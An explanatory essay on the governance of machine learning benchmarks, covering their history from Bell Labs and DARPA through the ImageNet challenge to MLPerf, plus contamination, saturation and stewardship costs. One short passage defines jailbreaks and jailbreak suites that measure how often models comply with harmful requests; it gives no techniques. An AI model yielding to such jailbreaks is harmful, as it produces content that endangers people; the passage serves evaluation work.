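# How machine learning benchmarks are governed, from ImageNet to jailbreak suites

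## What a benchmark is and which decisions govern it

A machine learning benchmark is a shared test for comparing methods. It consists of a task, a set of test data, a metric (the rule that turns results into a number) and a scoring procedure. All four stay fixed so that scores from different laboratories are comparable. Researchers used benchmarks for reading handwritten characters around 1960 and for recognising speech in the 1980s, and they now use them for most of what models do, including resisting misuse. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" of the field, which is that a new algorithm gains acceptance largely by beating the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark.

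Someone has to maintain an influential benchmark. Its governance consists of the decisions that remain after its first release: who may submit results, who holds the answers, who corrects errors, who numbers the versions and who retires it.

### A benchmark of 1,200 leaves

Suppose a botanist collects 1,200 photographs of leaves and labels each one oak, birch or maple. The labelled photographs are a dataset. She splits them into 800 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. A team fits its model to the training photographs, then uses the validation photographs to make any remaining choices, such as which of two designs to keep. It runs the finished model on the test photographs only at the end. If the model labels 170 of the 200 correctly, its accuracy is 85%, which estimates how well it would do on new photographs of similar leaves. The estimate is valid only if the team didn't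 use the test photographs to build the model.

The dataset needs a scoring rule to become a benchmark, because without one, two teams could score the same model differently. If a model gives no answer for 20 of the 200 test leaves and gets 170 of the others right, a team that divides by 200 reports 85%, while a team that divides by 180 reports 94%. The scores become comparable once the botanist fixes the rule and publishes a script that applies it. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition that a community of researchers must adopt the test as its common framework. Adoption is often haphazard. According to *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a team may choose a dataset for convenience and publish a successful paper, after which reviewers and rivals expect the next team to use the same data.

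Several related terms are easy to confuse with "benchmark". A leaderboard is a public ranking of submitted methods by their scores. A challenge is an organised contest on a benchmark, with entrants, rules, usually a deadline and sometimes a prize. A suite is a group of benchmarks or tests that people run and report together. The botanist, for example, might add a benchmark for bark and another for flowers, and average the three scores.

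A good score on the leaves shows that a model can tell three kinds of tree apart in one person's photographs, not that it knows botany. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. Raji and colleagues argue that the field's best-known benchmarks fall short on it, using the examples of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled images, and GLUE, a suite of English-language tasks. Researchers read ImageNet scores as progress towards general vision and GLUE scores as progress towards general language understanding, but no finite collection of data can represent either ability.

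### What is left to decide after release

A week after publication, a user tells the botanist that five of the test leaves are mislabeled. She is the benchmark's steward, the person or body with authority to change, correct or end it. She has already done one round of curation, which means choosing the items, checking their answers and removing bad ones, and now she must decide whether to do another. If she corrects the five labels, the model that scored 170 may score 173 without having changed, and old scores will no longer be comparable with new ones. The usual remedy is a version, a numbered, frozen state of the benchmark within which scores can be compared. *DeepFact* (2026), which presents a benchmark for the factual accuracy of AI-written research reports, requires its maintainers to publish a changelog with each version and anyone who reports a result to name the version used.

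A test can also become outdated even if it contains no errors. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), an interview study of people who build benchmarks for bias, toxicity and mental health, uses the term "concept drift" for when the real-world meaning of what a test measures changes while its items stay the same.

The botanist must also decide whether to publish the test labels. If she does, anyone can compute a score without her help, but anyone can also tune a model to those 200 leaves. If she keeps them private, entrants must send her their predictions, and she must run a server and decide how often each team may submit. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes the same trade-off for tests of the most advanced models. Open benchmarks make results easier to reproduce but lose validity quickly, while private ones protect their test items but let the firms being tested gain control of them unless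 the procedures are transparent and the people who run them are independent. Both parts of this conclusion are plausible, but they come from a theoretical model, not a count of cases.

Published answers lead to contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. This can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, which can include pages where a test is posted. Orr and Kang cite a dataset commonly used to train language models that turned out to include evaluation examples from GLUE.

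A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are too close together to tell models apart. If the ten best entries all name between 197 and 199 leaves correctly, their ranking depends on a difference of at most two photographs. And if the five wrong labels are still in place, an entry that scores 198 must have reproduced at least three of the mistakes, which suggests leaked answers more than skill. The botanist may eventually retire the benchmark by announcing that it should no longer be treated as a current measure. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) advises developers to write a retirement plan when they create the benchmark, including where they will archive its parts.

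Some benchmarks contain test items that are themselves hazardous. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce content that it would normally refuse to produce, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak suite collects such inputs, or the harmful requests behind them, and measures how often a model complies. Deciding what to publish is harder for its steward than for the steward of an ordinary benchmark, because the material that lets other researchers check a result may also help an attacker.

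Many benchmarks have no visible arrangement for maintenance or user feedback. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks for language models. All but one gave the public access to their materials, yet 45 had no clear maintenance plan and 35 had no public channel for feedback. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks, lists 137 stale code repositories. An inactive repository is weak evidence of neglect, because a test that is meant to stay fixed may need no edits for years. A missing feedback channel is stronger evidence, because users who find bad labels have no agreed place to report them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers an economic explanation. Downloading a benchmark takes nothing away from other users, but maintaining it takes somebody's time, and a benchmark degrades if its makers publish it once and never curate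 it.

### Where the practice came from

Computer buyers were using benchmarks by the early 1960s, running the same program on several machines to see which was worth the money. Raji and colleagues trace this practice to the Auerbach Corporation's Standard EDP Reports of 1962, which measured machines on prototype tasks so that customers didn't have to weigh every feature of every vendor's product. By 1976 benchmarking was common, and the US government chose computer systems using libraries of mock programs for jobs such as file management and word processing. The buyers who commissioned these tests had good reason to want them fair, because they would have to live with a wrong answer.

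In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs made what Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, call the first machine learning benchmark. They built a scanner and recorded 1,800 handwritten characters, the 26 capital letters and ten digits from each of 50 writers, and used the data to check other people's claims. One method's inventors had reported an accuracy of 78.4%, but Orr and Kang note that its accuracy on the Bell Labs characters was 19.6%. Woody Bledsoe, one of the inventors, asked for the punch cards and tried again, training on 40 writers and testing on the other ten, and got an error rate of about 60%. This may have been the first time data was split into training and test sets.

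Highleyman then offered copies of the data to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage. He called the data a "temporary standard" and warned that a proper standard should be more complete. By 1963 he had left the field. Perhaps fewer than twenty copies went out. A later team found that people misread 15.7% of the characters and concluded that the field needed larger and better data, but decades passed before such a dataset came into wide use.

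The practice took hold in the 1980s because a funder needed it. According to *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's 2010 obituary of the speech researcher, the trouble began with John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs. Pierce had chaired the committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 he attacked speech recognition in a published letter, writing, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, without learning anything the next group could build on. Most American speech research shrank to very limited problems, but Jelinek's group at IBM carried on, comparing algorithms on stable training and test sets with automatically calculated metrics. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a speech programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted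 the idea and had research groups compete in this way.

The arrangement is now known as the common task framework. It has three elements:

1. a public set of training data, with the right answer attached to each example;
2. a group of enrolled competitors, who all try to learn from those data a rule that predicts the answers;
3. a neutral scorer, who runs each competitor's rule on test data that the competitors have not seen and reports the result.

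Each element gave funders an answer to part of Pierce's attack. Competitors could not pick flattering examples, and a sponsor with no expertise in speech could read the scores. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, says that no other kind of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. Liberman adds that small yearly gains, visible in the scores, later justified steady funding through decades without a commercially decisive product. The shared data also let newcomers join without first building their own.

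Early benchmarks did not always fit the three elements neatly. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set out the rules for the first round, in which Carnegie Mellon University and the contractor BBN tested their speech recognisers. The National Bureau of Standards, a government body with no system of its own in the contest, picked the test recordings: 100 sentences for systems meant to understand any speaker and 100 for systems trained on particular speakers. But BBN's request for a full set of training recordings for every test speaker in the second group strongly influenced the choice of speakers. BBN had also written the 2,200 sentences from which the test drew, and both competitors had the whole list. Some of the grammars in their systems were fitted to that list, including the test sentences, which is contamination by any modern definition.

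Pallett's rules forbade competitors to tune their systems on the test material, but allowed them to reuse it to show the effect of a different grammar or algorithm. He acknowledged that such broad exceptions amounted to training on the test and limited its future use. Sites had to calculate the percentage of correct sentences over every sentence in the test, including any that a system rejected. Each site still did its own scoring with its own software, even though neutral scoring was the element outsiders were supposed to trust most. The Bureau supplied standard scoring software only for the next round, in October 1987.

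Researchers disagreed about the bargain from the start. Liberman writes that many complained the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers. The older ones remembered DARPA's "patient money", which required no deliverables, from the time before benchmarks. Some regretted the loss of support for ideas that did not score well immediately. Others said that common tests had brought people together and weeded out elegant methods that did not work.

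Outside DARPA's programmes, researchers adopted the shared data but mostly not the scorer. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began distributing datasets over the internet so that he and others could compare learning algorithms on the same tasks. His collection became the UCI Machine Learning Repository. It had no enrolled competitors or hidden answers, and researchers adopted it quickly because it was easy to use. Hardt and Recht report that by 1995 critics were blaming it for many dull papers about tiny improvements.

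MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Chris Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun introduced in 1998, worked in much the same way. It drew on government data in which census employees had written the training digits and high-school students had written the test digits. The curators mixed the two groups so that a method would not fail just because different people had written the test digits. They published 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with the answers, and LeCun kept an informal leaderboard on a personal website. In February 1999 the error rates there ranged from 12% for a simple linear method down to 0.7%, or 70 wrong digits. Many ordinary networks now get fewer than 50 wrong, and researchers widely regard the test as too easy for current work.

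They still use it more than two decades later. Highleyman's characters, which came with a frank warning about their limits, fell out of use. People can evidently keep using a benchmark after it has lost its value as a measure, and candour about its flaws will not keep it in use. Which decisions after a release make a benchmark last, and which give people good reason to trust its scores?

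## How a benchmark becomes a field's shared target

A benchmark can be available, widely used, or accepted as the measure of progress, and people often confuse the three. It is available if researchers can obtain the data and the scoring rule, and widely used if many of them report results on it. It is accepted if researchers change their minds about a method because of its score on the benchmark, and if reviewers object to a paper that omits that score. Highleyman's characters were available, but few people used them. MNIST is still widely used, but few researchers would now accept it as a measure of progress.

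A working download link shows that a benchmark is available, and counting papers measures its use. Acceptance is harder to observe because it lies in how people react to a result. The ImageNet challenge is a good place to look for it because people reacted quickly and the organisers kept dated records of who entered and how they scored.

### The ImageNet challenge, 2010 to 2017

ImageNet is a collection of photographs arranged under the concepts of WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts. According to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the challenge used 1,000 categories, none of which contained another, with about 1.2 million training images. In the first year the organisers drew the categories at random and then removed obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they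 added a task in which entrants had to draw a box around the object, and replaced 321 categories that didn't suit it, such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they swapped in 90 dog breeds, and after that they left the list alone while the rest of ImageNet kept growing.

The contest ran to a yearly timetable, and its first year had all three elements of the common task framework. According to ImageNet (2010), registration opened on 3 May, when the organisers also released the training images, 50,000 labelled validation images and a development kit. The kit showed entrants how to train on the data and included code for calculating the error score. The organisers released the test images, without labels, on 16 June. Entrants had until 30 August to run their methods on these images and upload the predictions to a submission server. The organisers published full results on 3 September and invited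 the winning teams to present their methods at a workshop in Crete on 11 September.

Each photograph had one official label, even if it showed several things. To avoid punishing a method for naming a bicycle that really was in the picture, the organisers let it name five categories per photograph and counted the answer as right if any of them matched. If d is 0 when the *j*-th label for photograph *i* is correct and 1 when it is wrong, the "top-5 error" over *N* photographs is:

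error = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ minⱼ d(*i*, *j*)

Besides top-5 error, the ImageNet organisers tried a stricter score that counted only the first label, and one that penalised confusing a dog with a container ship more heavily than confusing two breeds of dog. All three ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5 error.

Much of this design came from PASCAL VOC, an annual object-recognition contest that began in 2005. In 2010 it had 20 categories and 19,737 images. Its organisers helped run the ImageNet challenge from 2010 to 2012, when the two contests shared a workshop. The partnership probably helped the new benchmark a lot, since the people best able to judge its results already attended the workshop.

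It was not an obvious success at first. The table gives the number of teams and the winning image classification error for each year that Russakovsky and colleagues cover. The errors are for entries that used only the supplied training data, and the team counts include teams that entered only the other tasks.

| Year | Teams | Winner in classification | Top-5 error | Type of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
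| 2010 | 11 | NEC, Illinois and Rutgers | 28.2% | support vector machine |
| 2011 | 4 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | support vector machine |
| 2012 | 6 | SuperVision (University of Toronto) | 16.4% | neural network |
| 2013 | 24 | Clarifai | 11.7% | neural networks, averaged |
| 2014 | 36 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | neural network |

The early winners applied support vector machines, which learn a boundary between categories, to image features that engineers had designed by hand. The 2012 winners, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton from Toronto, used a convolutional neural network, which learns its own features from the raw pixels. Their network had 60 million adjustable parameters, and they trained it on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The runner-up that year had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous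 year's winner. ImageNet (2012) lists three invited talks at the workshop in Florence that October, with the Toronto team's talk last.

More teams entered the ImageNet challenge in 2013 than in its first three years combined. The vast majority used convolutional networks, and by 2014 almost all did. That year the organisers also tested people on the task. One person, who had practised on 500 images, got 5.1% of a sample of 1,500 test images wrong, compared with 6.8% for Google's network. A second person, who had practised on 100, got 12.0% of a smaller sample wrong.

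The rules changed as companies joined. From 2014, teams could train on outside data in a separate track. ImageNet (2017) describes "open" entries, which had to reveal most details of their method, and "closed" entries, which needed only an abstract. Closed entries allowed firms that could not disclose their methods to take part, but the organisers reserved more workshop time for teams that could. On 26 July 2017, the day of the last workshop, the organisers handed the three remaining contests to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions.

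The benchmark continued after the annual contest ended. ImageNet still offered an evaluation server for the 2012–2017 classification test, and in October 2019 the organisers issued an updated test set.

### Did ImageNet cause the progress measured on it?

Many researchers credit the benchmark itself with what happened after 2012. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, a 2023 collection of interviews, the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that ImageNet and benchmarks like it catalysed the rise of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Without them, he thinks, acceptance might have taken many more years. The causal claim rests on four premises:

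1. The methods improved, and the test did not simply get easier.
2. The winning methods needed something that ImageNet supplied.
3. The contest result persuaded researchers to change methods.
4. Without ImageNet, nothing else would have had the same effect at about the same time.

The improvement was almost certainly real. The test images stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, while the winning error fell from 16.4% to 6.7%. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test images many times to measure how much each score could vary by chance. Their 99.9% interval for the Toronto entry ran from 16.0% to 16.8%, and the runner-up's began at 25.7%. The organisers estimated that about 0.3% of the labels were wrong, far too few to produce such a gap. Comparisons with 2010 and 2011 are less exact because the categories changed.

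The quantity of data alone does not explain the networks' success. TinyImages, a 2008 collection of 80 million very small pictures, was far larger than the challenge's training set, though nobody had checked its labels by hand. The challenge's own 1.2 million training images were already available in 2010 and 2011, when support vector machines won. In 2012 the Toronto team submitted some entries trained on additional ImageNet pictures, but this lowered its error only from 16.4% to 15.3%.

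The organisers added a harder task, object detection, in 2013. By their figures, the winning score rose from 22.6 out of 100 that year to 43.9 in 2014, but the training data had also grown. When a University of Amsterdam team retrained its 2013 method on the 2014 data, its score rose from 22.6 to 26.3. The team's new method scored 32.0 on the same data, so the better method added more to its score than the extra images did. These comparisons are between a large dataset and a somewhat larger one, however, so they give little evidence of how a network would have done on PASCAL VOC's twenty thousand pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues believe that the breakthroughs would have been impossible at a smaller scale, which is plausible, but they built the large dataset and are hardly neutral.

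Faster processors are the other obvious explanation. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of researchers during the change to deep learning, notes that deep networks had been discussed for decades, but that most of the field thought them computationally impractical until GPUs removed the obstacle. The Toronto team probably could not have won without GPUs, but its rivals could buy them too. The Amsterdam team that won the 2011 contest in locating objects had trained a support vector machine on a GPU, and that did not transform the field. The 2012 result required a method that could use both the chips and the data, which explains why neither had been enough before.

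There is good evidence that the contest changed minds, though it is slightly weaker than the entry lists suggest. Contestants have every reason to copy last year's winner, so their switch to neural networks does not by itself show that the wider field was persuaded. But Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning", which only striking results on a widely understood benchmark began to overcome. Those results were convincing because the losing teams had entered under the same rules and had known the metric beforehand, and nobody outside the organising team had the test labels.

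There is little evidence about what would have happened without ImageNet. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) argues that deep learning took over because it benefited more than any other approach from large datasets and better computing, not because of a major intellectual advance. If this is right, some other large collection of labelled images would probably have served within a few years. Wilson's "many more years" is a participant's judgement and can't be tested. ImageNet was probably one of several necessary conditions, and brought the change forward by supplying training data and making the result hard to dismiss, though how much time it saved is unknown.

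### Most benchmarks never become targets

Most benchmarks are used much less than ImageNet. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in computer vision and language processing, using data from Papers With Code, a website where researchers recorded benchmark results. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks, or 51%, had results from three or more points in time. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. The figure for computer vision was 21%.

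These numbers probably understate how much benchmarks are used, because Papers With Code missed many results. The team picked 20 datasets at random, read a sample of 365 papers that cited them, and estimated that about 291 papers had set new records on those datasets. Papers With Code listed 95, roughly a third. A benchmark that looks abandoned in the data may therefore have users who never recorded their results on the site.

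Ott and colleagues then compared 20 of the popular datasets with 20 of the unpopular ones. A popular dataset typically had results from 14 papers, and an unpopular one from two. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. Beginning as part of a competition made no visible difference, since two of the popular datasets and three of the unpopular ones had done so. Forty datasets are too few for firm conclusions, and a leaderboard may be a sign of careful work as much as a cause of popularity. But the comparison is evidence against the simple lesson from ImageNet that a steward can make a dataset popular just by holding a competition.

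Use has also been growing more concentrated. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied 133 research tasks, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis, with 49,008 recorded uses of 2,063 datasets. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If a task has *n* datasets, *x*ᵢ is the number of uses of dataset *i*, and x̄ is the average number of uses, then:

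G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²x̄)

They multiplied this by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. A task with four datasets, used 70, 10, 10 and 10 times, scores 0.60, the median score in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, the team estimated that concentration rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was weaker in language processing.

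The same study found that researchers often pass over suitable datasets built for their task. At the median across tasks, researchers had built 62.5% of the datasets specifically for the task, but 57.8% of the papers that used a dataset borrowed one made for something else. In image generation, only 7.5% of papers tested their method on data designed for image generation. Koch and colleagues suggest that researchers gain credibility by competing on a dataset everyone recognises, even when a more specific one would be technically better.

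Twelve institutions introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 dataset uses that Koch and colleagues could trace to an origin. This gives a few universities, companies and public bodies a good deal of influence over what others work on, whether or not they seek it. The team notes that some concentration is healthy, because large datasets are expensive to build and a field can't compare methods if everyone uses a different test. Their data come from Papers With Code and inherit its gaps. A high Gini coefficient shows that researchers share a target but doesn't measure how good that target is.

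### When the choice of tasks picks the winner

When a field judges methods by a few tests, the choice of tests can change the ranking. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed this in *The Benchmark Lottery* using SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks that followed GLUE. They took the scores of more than 55 models and recalculated the ranking for every possible selection of tasks. Across the 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, six different models came first, and there were nearly 60 different orderings of the top three. A researcher could therefore make any of those six models rank first by choosing which four tasks to report.

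Dehghani and colleagues found the same thing in computer vision when they compared 32 models on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. Its 19 tasks are grouped into ordinary photographs, specialised images such as medical scans, and tasks about the layout of a scene, and each group had a different winner. Rankings on single tasks had an average correlation of about 0.6 with the overall ranking, where 1 would mean the same order, and on a few tasks the correlation was negative.

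A narrow lead in an average score depends heavily on who chose the tasks, but a large lead across several tasks is good evidence of a better method. Many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of one design with similar scores, so small changes could reorder them. By contrast, the Toronto network led by nearly ten percentage points in 2012, and it won at locating objects as well as naming them, although both tasks used the same photographs.

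Reviewers' expectations help keep established benchmarks in use, and Dehghani and colleagues describe how authors learn to choose the safe ones. The team checked papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and all of them reported GLUE results. Seven of the eight GLUE tasks they counted require a model to compare two or more pieces of text, which favours designs that process the pieces together. A generation of models competed on these tasks, although no one had decided that comparing texts was the essence of understanding language. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other plausible tasks might have encouraged other designs.

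### Does a shared target narrow research?

Koch and Peterson make the broadest version of this complaint. They interviewed 45 people from government, universities and industry, and tracked how often 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 mentioned five approaches to AI. They argue that peers used to judge work slowly, weighing accuracy against simplicity, cost and how well anyone could explain a result, and that benchmarks replaced this with a fast judgement of accuracy alone. Deep learning's accuracy improved most reliably with more data and computing power, so it crowded out the other approaches. They call the outcome an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single very productive crop.

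*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms of AI evaluation, highlights the part of Koch and Peterson's account about methods that faded after about 2014, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, which reason with explicit probabilities. Koch and Peterson argue that if only record accuracy earns a prestigious publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones". *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should judge research by its ideas instead of its scores, adds that many of the small gains people chase are no larger than the variation from one training run to the next.

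The decline of the older methods is weak evidence that benchmarks did harm. Researchers would also have abandoned support vector machines if they were simply worse at most of what people wanted done, and publication counts would look the same either way. Showing that benchmarks eliminated something valuable would require an example of a neglected approach that later proved its worth, or a comparable field that judged its work differently and kept more approaches in use. Koch and Peterson don't regard the field's acceptance of outside goals and narrow tests as purely a loss. They say the field made its most dramatic progress afterward, and largely because of that change.

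Their history also shows that the earlier arrangement favoured insiders. From the 1960s to the 1980s, DARPA gave large sums of "patient money" to a handful of groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the recipients, recalled that outsiders saw an "in" group and an "out" group, and that students of the right people were in. Some programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged it partly by how nervous the speaker seemed. An approach could also fail because its advocates lost standing. *Perceptrons*, published by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1969, proved that simple neural networks could not solve a certain class of problems and dismissed most writing about them as scientifically worthless. The book badly damaged the reputation of Frank Rosenblatt, the networks' chief advocate, at a time when the field had no common test for comparing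 the two sides' systems.

The best reply to the charge that benchmarks narrow a field is that a common measure lets people win on results when they could not win on reputation. It also helped a growing field to function. Older language researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that everybody at their conferences had once known everybody else, and some thought benchmarks caught on because researchers could no longer keep track of the work through personal networks. The ImageNet entry lists support the point about reputation. The winning entry in 2013 had one named contributor, Matthew Zeiler of Clarifai. Andrew Howard, who entered alone through a consulting firm, came fourth in 2014 with an error of 8.1%, statistically tied with a team from Microsoft Research. One 2013 entry, from a self-employed person and a high-school student in California, got 82% of the images wrong, but the organisers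 scored it by the same rule as every other entry.

The Toronto team is an imperfect example of an outsider. Hinton was already a leading figure in neural networks, so the team was an outsider more in its method than in its standing. Its method also won by a wide margin on the first attempt. Dehghani and colleagues point out that a completely new approach usually starts behind, because its competitors have had years of tuning on the same test. An outsider with an immediate ten-point lead does very well under a shared benchmark, but one whose idea needs five years of work to match the leaders still depends on a funder or reviewer who is willing to overlook the score.

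## Who runs a benchmark and who pays for its upkeep

Once a field adopts a benchmark as its target, whoever can change it can redirect the work of everyone who competes on it. Its creators don't always keep that power. It may pass to a committee or to the owner of a website, and sometimes a funder holds part of it from the start.

### Six kinds of steward

| Steward | Who can change the test | Who usually pays | Example |
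|---|---|---|---|
| Founding authors | The authors, at any time | Their grants or employers | MNIST |
| Yearly organising committee | The committee, between contests | Universities and sponsors | ImageNet challenge |
| Open-source maintainers | Anyone can propose a change, and a few people with editing rights accept or refuse it | Volunteers and their employers | BIG-bench |
| Industry consortium | The members, by consensus or vote | The members, through fees | MLPerf |
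| Evaluation institute | The institute's staff, within the limits of their contracts | Grants and commissions | FrontierMath |
| Hosting platform | The uploader controls the data, and the platform controls the site and its rankings | The platform's owner | Open LLM Leaderboard |

The researchers who created a benchmark can fix an error quickly, but nothing obliges them to. A committee that runs a yearly contest has to review its test before each round, as the ImageNet organisers did when they replaced categories in 2011 and 2012. Once the contest ends, the committee no longer has deadlines that require a review.

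BIG-bench is a collection of language tasks. Outside researchers from many institutions wrote much of it and submitted their tasks through GitHub, but the organisers decided what to include. An evaluation institute pays staff to build, run and maintain its tests. It has to find money for their salaries, and the companies whose models it tests may be the most willing funders.

Hosting platforms have the least settled role. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) recommends that platforms require a named contact for each dataset, assign a new version number whenever a file changes, and help mark datasets that their makers have withdrawn. But several popular data repositories, including Zenodo and Mendeley, see themselves as infrastructure and do not review what people upload. A user who finds an error there has to rely on the uploader to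 fix it, and the uploader may no longer be reachable.

### How MLPerf works

MLCommons, the industry consortium, has the most elaborate written rules of the six. It is a non-profit with more than 125 members, including chipmakers, cloud companies and academics. Its MLPerf benchmarks compare computer systems, not the intelligence of models. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of accuracy, and MLPerf Inference measures how fast it runs trained models. MLCommons (2026) counts more than 90,000 results and says that governments and companies rely on them when they buy equipment.

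MLPerf measures speed, so leaked answers are a minor worry. Entrants can cheat more easily by running a slightly lighter computation than everyone else. Catching this requires someone who can read the code, so MLPerf has entrants check each other's submissions.

Each suite has a working group that decides which tests to include. Under the MLCommons rules in force in May 2024, adding a test takes about seven months. The group first decides how many tests it can handle, then considers members' proposals for subjects to add or drop. A task force drafts the new test, and an advisory board, meant to include people who will not be competing, approves it or sends it back. The group then accepts the test by consensus or, failing that, by a vote. It can add at most two tests per round and aims for one or none. Nobody may change the code in the four weeks before entries are due.

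Entrants must register and start attending meetings at least eight weeks before the deadline. A typical round then runs as follows:

1. **Week 0.** Entrants submit their results, logs and code by 1 p.m. Pacific time on Friday. Half an hour later a chair sends them all a summary of everyone's results.
2. **Week 1.** Entrants inspect one another's code and file objections by Friday.
3. **Week 2.** Entrants respond to the objections against them, and a review committee rules on each one.
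4. **Week 3.** Entrants submit corrected code. Wednesday is their last chance to withdraw a result.
5. **Week 4.** MLCommons publishes all the results at once, and the code becomes public.

Every entrant must take part in reviewing. The organisers rank entrants by how many results they submitted and pair them off down the list, so that firms with similar workloads check each other. Every other entrant can read the code too, which makes it harder for two firms to agree to go easy on each other. An objection must name the offending lines and the rule they break. If the committee upholds it, the entrant has to fix the code, withdraw the result, or move it to the "open" division, where entries need not match the reference version of the model. The committee may overlook an error that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the ranking.

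The committee consists of the working group chairs, two officers of the consortium and a representative of each entrant. Under the rules, it tries to reach "grudging consensus", and if that fails, each entrant has one vote. Officers and chairs who are not competing vote only to break a tie, and if none of them will vote, a random number generator decides. Entrants may vote on objections to their own results. The justification given in the rules is that this is a practical "balance of interests", because their rivals are also on the committee.

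MLCommons also has a rule against advertising products that are never released. A firm may enter a "preview" system that customers cannot yet buy, but it must enter the finished system in a later round, normally the next one. If the finished system is slower, or the firm doesn't enter it, MLCommons marks the preview result as invalid. Any member can challenge a published result if correcting it would reduce performance by more than 5%. At least four chairs screen the complaint, and if it has merit, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest.

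Rivals are probably good at catching each other's shortcuts, since few people have more skill or motive to find them. They are less good at protecting outsiders, because no voting entrant has a reason to object to a rule that suits every entrant but misleads buyers. The committee's discussions and votes are confidential, and MLCommons keeps the private repository of entrants' objections only until it publishes or discontinues the next relevant round. Outsiders can inspect the final code but can't find out how many entries broke the rules at first, or who let them through.

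### From two rounds a year to continuous entry

The Training and Inference suites each aim for two rounds a year, and MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* still gave that schedule in June 2026. Buyers and vendors found this slow. In March 2026 MLCommons demonstrated MLPerf Endpoints, which sends requests over a network to a running AI service and measures how fast the answers come back. From the second quarter of 2026, firms could submit Endpoints results at any time, subject to the same peer review and audit. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* notes that this lets a vendor include official scores in the launch material for a new product.

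Continuous entry has a drawback that the consortium has said little about in its announcements. Under a shared deadline, firms commit to their entries before they know their rivals' scores, and they all have to review at the same time. With continuous entry, a firm can wait for a rival's result and submit only when it can do better. It also has less reason to spend a week reading other people's code when it has no entry of its own under review.

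### What MLPerf costs and whom it favours

The October 2025 version of MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists membership at $90,000 a year plus a $90,000 joining fee for companies with at least 500 employees, and $18,000 a year plus $18,000 to join for those with 10 to 499. In November 2024, MLCommons' *Join Our Community* listed the large-company fee as $75,000 a year. Academics join free, as do very small organisations if the board approves.

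These fees are trivial for a large chipmaker. A firm with 50,000 employees pays $1.80 per employee each year, while a firm with ten pays $1,800 per employee. Large charities and government bodies pay the same $90,000 as large companies but get no voting rights. The lack of a vote is odd for governments, which are among the biggest buyers of computers and ran their own benchmark tests in the 1970s.

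Anyone can become an MLCommons affiliate for free, but affiliates take part silently and cannot submit results. The *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* restrict official review to members and MLCommons' test partners. Anyone else who runs an MLPerf test and publishes the score must say that it is unverified.

The obstacle for universities is hardware, since academics pay no fee. In *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, writing from within an MLCommons working group, list heavy resource demands and the shortage of specialised machines among the main barriers to benchmarking. They add that current benchmarks often reward peak performance on the largest systems, which is little help to a laboratory with a few graphics cards deciding what to buy. The entry lists fit this account. None of the 24 organisations MLCommons named when it announced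 the Training results of June 2026 was a university, and most make or rent out computers. Academics are better represented in Inference, where an entry can be much smaller. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) quotes the head of MLPerf welcoming two academic participants, a team from the University of Florida and Amitash Nanda, who entered alone.

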